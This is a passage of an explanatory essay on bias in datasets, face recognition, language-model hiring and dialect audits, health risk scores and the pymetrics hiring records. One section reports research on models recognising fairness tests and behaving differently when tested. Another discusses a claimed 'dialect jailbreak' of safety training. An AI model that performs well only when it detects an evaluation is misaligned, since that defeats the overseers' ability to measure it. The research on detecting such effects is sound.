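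Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested this hope in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*. They ran 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger through a program that scores text as hateful, targeted or aggressive. A caption failed if any of its three scores was above 0.5, and the share that failed was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. However, one of the paper's examples, which scored 0.517 for aggression, asks readers to tell a man "to BURN these pants!!" Mistakes of that kind presumably occur in both datasets, so the increase may well be real, but the share of captions that failed isn't a measure of how much hate speech each dataset contains.

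A more important test looked at models trained on the two datasets. These models are of a type called CLIP, after the OpenAI original, and they measure how well a caption fits a picture. The researchers showed them faces from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers had stated their own race, and offered eight captions. One was "human being", and the others were insulting, such as "criminal", "thief" and "gorilla". If $s_i$ is the similarity between the face and caption $i$, the usual formula for the probability of that caption is

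$$P_i=\frac{e^{t s_i}}{\sum_j e^{t s_j}},$$

where $t$ is typically about 100. The eight probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can't answer "none of these". Small differences also become large ones. If the similarity of "criminal" rises by 0.01 and nothing else changes, the odds of that caption multiply by $e$, or about 2.7.

In the 2023 study, the move to the larger dataset doubled the rate at which the model called Black women criminals and quintupled it for Black men. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated the test with 14 models, and the results depended on the size of the model. Birhane and colleagues give these changes in the probability of "criminal":

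| | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | up 65% | down 20% |
| Latino men | up 69% | down 47% |

The Mozilla Foundation's *New research scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024) presented the increase as a general effect of bigger datasets, but the right-hand column contradicts that. The test does show that more data can't be relied on to remove the association, and can make it considerably worse in the larger models, which developers tend to prefer.

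The test has other limits. The percentages are relative, so "up 65%" could mean a rise from 10% to 16.5% or from 40% to 66%. Two datasets are very few for a claim about scale, and these two differ in more than size. LAION kept a picture only if OpenAI's CLIP gave the picture and its text a high enough similarity score. The minimum was 0.30 for the smaller dataset and 0.28 for the larger, so the looser standard could have caused the damage instead of the extra data. No ordinary product requires a model to choose between "human being" and "gorilla", although a model that leans towards "criminal" for some faces may also do so when it captions or searches for pictures.

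*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examines the cause more directly. The researchers used software to find every person in the smaller dataset and label each one's apparent gender and race. Text about crime and other negative subjects appeared disproportionately with men and with people who looked Black or Middle Eastern. How often a gender and a concept occurred together in the data explained 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. That makes data the largest single cause of this bias, as Yann LeCun would have expected, but other causes also contribute substantially.

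In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION's largest dataset. LAION took the dataset down and released a version without 2,236 suspect links in August 2024.

### Text that filters throw away

Developers of language models start from web pages and filter out what they don't want. Google's C4 dataset, for example, excluded every page with a word from a list of obscenities and slurs, whether the word was used as an insult or between friends. Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that this filter had removed about 42% of the documents in African American English and 6% of those in white American English.

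Many newer filters are models that score a text's language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them in *Data Caricatures* (2025). They drew on a large web dataset for texts that a classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in African American Language and an equal number in mainstream white English, then added tweets, hip-hop lyrics and dialogues. Most of the filters were more likely to keep the mainstream English. African American Language made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents across the datasets the team examined. Haq and Saldías (2026) repeat these figures in *Dialect vs Demographics*.

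Filters can't account for most of this shortage. If a filter removes 42% of one dialect and 6% of everything else, it cuts that dialect's share by a little under two fifths, so a share of 0.18% would have been about 0.29% without it. About 14% of Americans are Black. Many of them don't speak the dialect, and those who do often write in another style, so nobody should expect 14% of web pages to be in it. The classifier probably misses some texts too. Still, most of the gap must arise before any filter runs, from who publishes on the web and what the crawlers collect. A fairer filter would help, but it wouldn't supply pages that were never there. (Whether finished models also judge speakers of the dialect more harshly is a separate question.)

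### *Gender Shades* and after

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the clearest success for auditing. It tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The usual test sets contained mostly light-skinned people, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of the darker-skinned women.

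Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later.

| Errors on darker-skinned women | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first test had improved a lot. The two companies added later did about as badly as those three had at the start, which suggests that public criticism led to the improvement rather than progress across the whole industry. But the three companies knew what the test looked like, so their programs may have improved less on other pictures.

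IBM also published a dataset, Diversity in Faces, with almost a million pictures balanced by skin tone, age and other features. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them, and measured the shapes of their skulls and faces. Crawford and Paglen saw this measuring as a return to craniometry, the nineteenth-century practice of measuring skulls to rank races. Prabhu and Birhane note that IBM had deleted the dataset by July 2020.

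Face recognition checks whether two pictures show the same person, which is a different task from guessing gender. The US standards institute, NIST, tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019. Wrong matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. The rates were highest for people from Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is a cause. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable gap when searching a database, so the gap isn't inevitable.

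Racial gaps in face recognition errors haven't disappeared. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the face search software that police use on their national database. At a loose setting, the software produced false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. The government said it had already bought a replacement in which testers had found no significant bias. Agencies can therefore get better software than they use, and a gap may last until they replace the old software.

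Measured gaps also depend on the pictures. *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (2025) tested gender-guessing models on seven sets of faces. On three sets of well-known people, all balanced between men and women, the same model could look biased against women on one and against men on another. In every set but the Chicago one, moreover, the dataset's makers had decided who was a man and who was a woman, so the "errors" are partly disagreements with the makers. (Whether such categories are valid at all is a further dispute.)

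### Asking first

Prabhu and Birhane had suggested replacing scraped pictures with pictures of people who consent and are paid. Sony's AI laboratory did this for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, which it described in *Nature* in November 2025. FHIBE contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants gave informed consent, were paid, and stated their own ancestry, age and pronouns. They can withdraw at any time, and Sony then removes their pictures.

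The extra information lets researchers look for the causes of a gap. Sony's team found that some models did worse on people who use "she", and traced part of this to those people's greater variety of hairstyles. With labels for gender alone, the team would have seen the gap but probably not this cause. They also found that a model that answers questions about pictures gave more toxic answers about people of African or Asian ancestry when asked what crime the person pictured had committed.

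FHIBE addresses the complaint about consent, but so far only for testing. A company can still test a model on FHIBE after training it on photographs of people who were never asked for permission. LAION-2B-en has over 200,000 times as many pictures, and nobody has shown how to collect billions of pictures the way FHIBE's were collected. Prabhu and Birhane foresaw another difficulty with their own proposal, which is that paying for pictures might mostly attract people who need the money.

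### Who gets classified

Crawford and Paglen think the clean-ups miss the main problem. They write that there is no "easy technical 'fix'" in deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones, because collecting and labelling pictures of people is itself political. But the fixes have had some effect. The ImageNet download no longer includes the category "loser", and Microsoft's program stopped misclassifying a fifth of darker-skinned women. Reducing errors also matters because a false match can put someone in jail. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to someone else.

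Crawford and Paglen's argument is stronger when it concerns how these systems are used. If the British police search had the same tiny error rate for everyone, it would be better at finding people, but the police would still decide whom to look for. Lyons, who disputes almost everything Crawford and Paglen wrote about his pictures, agrees with them here. He argues that fixing the categories can't repair surveillance, which always favours the watcher over the watched. Yang and colleagues concede part of the point, warning that a "safe" label may still be useless or unethical to apply to somebody's photograph. They would judge each use separately, and give the example of spotting swimmers to keep them safe.

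That seems more practical than treating every classification of people as oppressive, but a dataset's curators can't enforce it, because they don't control what others do with the data. The companies that sell the models have more control. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering gender guesses in its face-analysis service, even though it had made them far more accurate four years earlier, so improving their accuracy hadn't settled whether to sell them.

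## Do current language models treat social groups differently?

Microsoft could withdraw a feature that guessed people's gender from photographs, but a language model can infer gender from a name or a turn of phrase. If an employer asks a model whether to interview an applicant, it is hard to tell from real applications whether race or sex affects the answer, because applicants differ in many other ways too.

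Economists test human employers for discrimination with the *correspondence audit*. They send out invented applications that differ only in a cue to group membership, usually the name, and count the replies. In the best-known audit, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The method suits language models even better, because a researcher can give a model the same CV thousands of times under different names.

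### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran such an audit on 14 models from eight developers. They took 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. Each model saw one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview.

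Only the pairs that got two different answers carry any information about race. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, the white name alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black name alone in 443. The gap is therefore

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024}\times 100=2.12\ \text{percentage points}.$$

If race made no difference, those 1,396 pairs should have split about evenly, and a split this uneven would practically never happen by chance.

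The table lists the models in order of release. A plus sign means the model favoured white names or men, and brackets mark gaps that are not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of models.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |
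| Llama-3.3-70B | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | (−0.37) | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | (−0.40) | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | (−0.18) |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

No model released after 2023 detectably favoured white names or men. Seven clearly favoured Black names, and nine clearly favoured women. Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

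The apparent size of these gaps depends on the figure used. GPT-3.5 answered "yes" to 91% of applicants, so its gap meant about 2% fewer callbacks for Black names but about a quarter more rejections. The comparison with human employers also depends on the figure used. In a 2022 audit, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a gap of 2.1 points overall and 1.6 points within the same employer. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's gap exceeds the within-employer figure. It is almost exactly the same as the overall figure.

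The reversal rests on a single model from 2023. Release date also can't be the only factor, because the two Llama models came out within months of each other and the smaller one has by far the larger gap. GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" to 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, a difference the paper doesn't explain. The model also gave the two applicants different answers in 12% of the race pairs, but favoured each group almost equally often. Changing an applicant's name can therefore change the result even when the average gap is near zero.

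### Can an audit detect anything?

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested whether a pattern Martin Lukk had found in charitable aid also appears in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. In Lukk's study, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but ranked some of them lower when comparing them side by side. For each field, Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 applications, submitted each under 40 names, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four applicants.

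Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering three kinds of decision, three formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men). At the usual 5% level, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance alone. After they adjusted for this, none was significant. That includes the comparison in which Black job applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than white ones, about half the difference Lukk had found.

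A null result can also mean that the test is not sensitive enough to detect a gap. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps of known size to the medical rankings and tested whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

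The estimates are close, but the intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero, so the analysis could not distinguish them from zero. Lukk reported a penalty of only 0.067 places in the ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected 12,000 more ranked positions for job applicants, enough to rule out a penalty of that size against Black applicants. In lending and medicine, they could neither detect nor rule out a penalty of that size.

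A null result therefore rules out only gaps above a certain size, for the cue, format and applications tested, and doesn't certify a model as fair. Here the only cue was a name, and four of the five models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Vohra and Ravikiran themselves caution against reading their result as a certificate of fairness.

They also found that an audit can easily produce a false positive. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score about 0.4 points lower than white applicants, but a mistake in assigning names had put Black names on weaker applications. When they used the same applications for every group, the gap disappeared.

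### When the model spots the test

A model may also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models sets of four applications that were identical except for the names, each associated with a different race, and the models ranked them equal every time. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what it had been for. In 89% of cases, the answer was a test of fairness or bias.

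The models also ranked four applications equal every time when these differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those requests bias tests just as often. The earlier result may therefore not be good behaviour put on for a test, though it looks that way. Otherwise identical applications deserve equal ranks anyway, so the ties can't show whether a model has a hidden preference.

The researchers therefore disguised the test by varying the applicants' qualifications along with their names. The models then described only 2% of requests as bias tests. When the question came with multiple-choice answers, they described 70% of requests that way, but they did the same for 74% of similar requests that contained no racial comparison. Offering "a test of fairness" as an option evidently prompts models to choose it.

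No model identified the task as a bias test on its own when given single applications, the format Gao and colleagues used. Test recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal they found, although multiple-choice recognition rates for single applications ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The order in which applicants were listed affected their ranking about as much as any demographic factor. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places in the disguised rankings. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a much stronger order effect in the opposite direction with four other models. When shown two CVs, one plainly better, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the better one less than half the time if it came first.

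### Salaries and scores

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a CV audit from November 2026, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues gave five models 2,484 CVs and asked what salary each person should expect. Each CV came in twelve versions, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model did the task once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got a higher average estimate than the female ones, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Telling a model that it was a fairness-trained expert didn't reliably shrink the gap.

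The five models include GPT-4o-mini, which called women back more often than men in Gao's audit. In Keita's study, it valued the male version of a CV at $899 more than the female version when acting as an ordinary recruiter. The two results may be compatible, because Keita's versions differed in more than names and pronouns. For example, they described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When the researchers tested the two kinds of cue separately on 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimates, while masculine wording raised them by 1%. The other three models in this experiment responded to both kinds of cue when acting as the ordinary recruiter, and the male name, title and pronouns alone raised their estimates by 1.2% to 1.5%. Some of the wording could count as a qualification, since a "technical lead" may earn more than a "people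 manager".

Differences by race were inconsistent across models. They are also hard to interpret, because when Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicants' race, the models recognised the white versions as white only 8% of the time.

Older models showed the same split between hiring and pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis on seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across industries. The preference for hiring women therefore predates the 2024 models, and the single male-favouring model in Gao's audit is weak evidence about the rest of its generation.

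Roy and colleagues tested whether models score CVs differently by caste as well as race. They put 80 Indian names on each CV, some with surnames from the castes and tribes that India's constitution protects, and found no significant difference in scores. With American names, three of their four models showed no significant gaps either. But Nemotron-3-Ultra gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

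They also asked the models to invent names for people in various jobs. Fewer than 1 in 400 of the invented orthopaedic surgeons were women, compared with more than 90% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists. Surnames from the protected groups accounted for 8% to 11% of the total, though these groups are about 29% of India's population. A model can evidently score realistic applicants evenly and still follow strong stereotypes when it invents people for a job.

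### Judging people by how they write

Applicants also reveal their background in how they speak and write. In the 1960s, sociolinguists developed the *matched-guise technique*, in which listeners hear one person say the same thing in two accents and rate the speaker each time. Only the accent changes, so any difference in the ratings must come from it.

Valentin Hofmann and three colleagues adapted this for language models in *Nature* in 2024. They took pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and put each into a sentence such as "A person who says … is". They then compared how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective $x$ and $n$ pairs of texts, the score is

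$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{African American English}_i)}{P(x\mid \text{standard English}_i)}.$$

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. According to Haq and Saldías's summary of the results, models described African Americans rather favourably when the researchers named the race, but negatively when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was especially sharp in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The models also assigned speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases.

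*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) repeated a small part of this with newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose three adjectives from a list of six to describe whoever wrote a sentence. It chose "lazy" for 10 of 15 sentences in African American English and 3 of 15 in standard English, and "dirty" for 8 and 1 respectively. When asked whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it answered "janitor" for 14 of the 15 dialect sentences and about half of the standard ones. Phi-4 Mini showed much smaller differences. The sample is very small, and some pairs don't quite match: "I am exhausted after working all day" became "I be tired as hell after workin all day."

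In a larger study, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The models rated both versions of 2,019 tweets, the original in African American English and a crowd worker's rewrite in standard English. The researchers measured the effect as the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences, a version of Cohen's $d$. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

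When the models rated one tweet at a time, the standard-dialect versions got better ratings on nearly every trait. The effect was below 0.2 for "determination" and between 0.59 and 0.69 for "articulation". When the models rated both versions of a tweet together, the differences mostly grew. DeepSeek-V3's effects grew by 52% on average and exceeded 0.5 on eleven of the twelve traits, though some other Llama models didn't show this increase. Labelling the dialects in the side-by-side test widened the gap in ratings further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, which is the opposite of what Hofmann's results would suggest.

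The largest effects were on traits close to style, such as articulation and incoherence. The crowd workers may have tidied the tweets while translating them, and a model that rates an informal tweet as less articulate isn't necessarily responding to its author's race. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University designed a study to separate race from prestige. They added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the two American varieties, and had ten models assess the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the models linked different dialects with different stereotypes.

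### Stating a race and sounding like one

Haq and Saldías tested whether language models respond differently when users state their identity than when their dialect suggests it. They asked two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to finish about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia. In some versions of the prompt, the user wrote in standard English and claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

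Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete the sentence for a man who said he was Black than for one who said he was white. Qwen never failed. Almost none of Gemma's failures were outright refusals; it usually made conversation or asked for the full prompt.

Haq and Saldías call the better results for dialect users a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that writing in dialect bypasses the model's safety training. Their counts only partly support this. Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user's biography identified them as Black, 116 times when the user wrote in African American English, and 95 times when the user wrote in standard English and gave no identity. Most of the improvement must therefore come from leaving out the biography. The result for Singaporean English, 16 evasions, supports their claim better. The test of African American English also relies on a single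 invented sentence, which begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

A 2025 paper by Xuechunzi Bai and three colleagues found a similar contrast without using dialect. They adapted psychologists' implicit association test, in which people reveal stereotypes by how they pair words with groups. Haq and Saldías report that GPT-4 did well on standard bias benchmarks and mostly refused to agree with stereotyped statements, yet still produced stereotyped pairings. The stereotyping was strongest for race, followed by gender, health and religion, and larger models tended to show more of it. The test named the groups explicitly, and only the form of the question was indirect. Pairing words with groups is also quite different from making decisions about people, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no racial gap when newer models ranked job applicants side by side.

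### Accents

Some models now take speech directly, so they receive the user's accent along with the question. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' answers shift with accent, using two collections of real recordings. In the second collection, with 24 speakers, the shift was largest when people asked for advice (8.25 on the study's scale) and smallest when the model reviewed a job candidate (1.97). The models most sensitive to accent in one collection were mostly the most sensitive in the other, so this sensitivity seems to be a stable property of a model.

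*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used another language model to judge the quality of advice given to speakers with different accents. LFM2-Audio's advice scored 0.59 points lower for helpfulness when the speaker had an Eastern European accent rather than a southern British one. Qwen3-Omni's scores varied by only 0.14 across six accents. The tone was equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, so a user who got worse advice would have had little reason to suspect it. But when the judge instead picked the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

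Speech tests with set answers have found less difference in how models treat social groups. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models and describes them in its abstract as "relatively robust to demographic factors". The language of the question and the order of the answer options mattered much more.

### Has training removed the bias or only the symptom?

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to give the kinds of answers people want. Gao and colleagues think this second stage first reversed the bias and then, at least at OpenAI, brought it close to zero. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible. Models from eight developers all moved away from GPT-3.5's result, and Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised test, which the models rarely recognised, found no penalty in hiring. If training did this, a bias absorbed from unequal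 records isn't permanent, and measuring it probably helped developers remove it.

A less hopeful reading is that developers corrected how models respond to names because names are the usual test for bias. Researchers have used them since 2004, so any developer who cared about bias would have tried them. Three models appear in both name and dialect studies, and all three fit this reading. In Gao's audit, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each called back applicants with Black names more often than those with white names. Kondapally and colleagues found that the first two rated African American English less favourably, and Ullasci and colleagues found the same of Claude Haiku 4.5. A Black applicant could therefore be favoured for their name but marked down for their dialect.

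But the three comparisons change the task as well as the cue. Gao's models decided on interviews from tidy CVs, while the dialect studies asked models for opinions about short informal texts or the people who wrote them. In *VIBE*, accent mattered least when the model reviewed a job candidate. The less hopeful reading also predicts that models should behave best when race or dialect is explicit, since that is easiest to test. But explicit labels made things worse for Kondapally's models and for Haq and Saldías's Black users. I still slightly favor the less hopeful reading because of the three overlapping models, but it could easily be wrong.

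One experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers would take a model that still favours white names, perhaps a version saved before its second stage of training, and train it on CVs until the name gap disappeared. They would then have it make the same interview decisions with cues absent from that training: a cover letter in African American English, an accented interview answer, or membership of a Black professional society. If the gaps for these cues also shrank, the training would have changed something the cues share; if they stayed, it would have corrected only names. The dialect test would need a control letter in equally informal English with no link to race, and the researchers should plant gaps of known size to check that their tests can detect them.

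Kondapally and colleagues have come closest so far, in an attempt to repair Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this reduced the difference in scores on about half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, a format the training hadn't used, the difference shrank on four traits and grew on the other eight.

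## What happened when deployed systems were tested or corrected for fairness

A correction that works in one setting can fail in another, as with Kondapally and colleagues' repair of a language model. When the model is already in use, such a failure can deprive someone of medical care, a job or a benefit payment. Outsiders can rarely examine deployed systems, but the hospital, hiring company, college and city government in the following cases let researchers or reporters see their records.

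### A health score trained on cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put forward anyone scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

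At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results were consistent with the diagnoses. Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney problems than white patients with the same score.

The software didn't use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year, about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. A calibration test against costs would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they got less care. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes of the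 gap in care, including transport, jobs with inflexible hours, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. They conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, changing only what each model was trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

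| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model trained on illness identified fewer of the expensive patients and more of the sick ones, and it nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. An ideal selection would have raised that proportion further. When the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the hospital's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races were equally ill at the cut-off, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could have made this selection in advance, because it relied on illnesses recorded in the year the software was meant to predict.

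Doctors had the final say on most patients, but they corrected very little of the scores' racial bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random among people with the same scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this reduction was to be expected, since the new target included health and the researchers measured bias by health. Health seems the right measure for a programme meant for sick people. But the 84% comes from a calculation on past records,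 and in 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still hoping to put the improvement into a future version.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) write in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* that most work still adjusts models and thresholds, and that few substantial efforts address bias in the health data themselves. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use.

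Each side of the dispute can cite this case in its favor. Critics see a model that learned inequality from accurate records. In a comment assigned to students in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus blame systemic racism for the lower costs and argue that developers need to model the causes of discrimination before they can correct for it. Obermeyer and colleagues draw the more practical lesson that developers can fix this kind of bias by choosing a better target, without any new statistical technique. People who want one threshold for everybody can also accept the correction, because it keeps a single threshold and never uses race. But it doesn't address why Black patients got less care.

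### Hiring by computer game

Unlike the health software's maker, the hiring company pymetrics looked for racial bias and tried to remove it from every model it built. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

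Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as attention to risk, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. Applicants whose play resembled the employees' scored above 0.5 and were recommended. On average, 58.2% of applicants were recommended, and the rest were unlikely to have a human review their application. Researchers paid by pymetrics had inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the training procedure constrained the models to avoid unequal selection rates.

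The usual American yardstick for such rates is the four-fifths guideline, which regulators use to decide what deserves a closer look. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and a result below 0.8 fails. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, so the impact ratio is

$$\frac{52.5}{58.3}=0.90.$$

That passes comfortably, and the company's own researchers had earlier reported the same. But the guideline is meant for one job at a time, and nobody applies to all of pymetrics's clients at once. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the study's authors, explains the difference with a warehouse job and a finance job. With invented numbers, the example might look like this.

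| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.86 |
| Finance job | 35 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 105 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.95 |

The finance job fails, and adding the warehouse job hides it. A gap also has to be too large to blame on chance. The test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error,

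$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ the rate for both groups together. A $z$ of at least 1.96 counts as significant. For the finance job it is 2.15.

Bommasani and colleagues had enough data to run this test for Black applicants at 772 positions. At 82 of them (10.62%), Black applicants fell below four-fifths by a statistically significant margin. The researchers adjusted for the number of tests, so only about four of the 82 should be flukes. Without the adjustment, 136 positions fail. The 82 positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. That share is probably high in part because a real gap is easier to detect at positions with more applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions failed, and these received 14.74%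 of applications. If Black and Asian applicants to the failing positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

The study doesn't establish how models that pymetrics had built to pass ended up failing. One possibility is that pymetrics balanced each model on one set of people and employers then used it on another, since the applicants for a particular finance job aren't a random sample of the people in any database.

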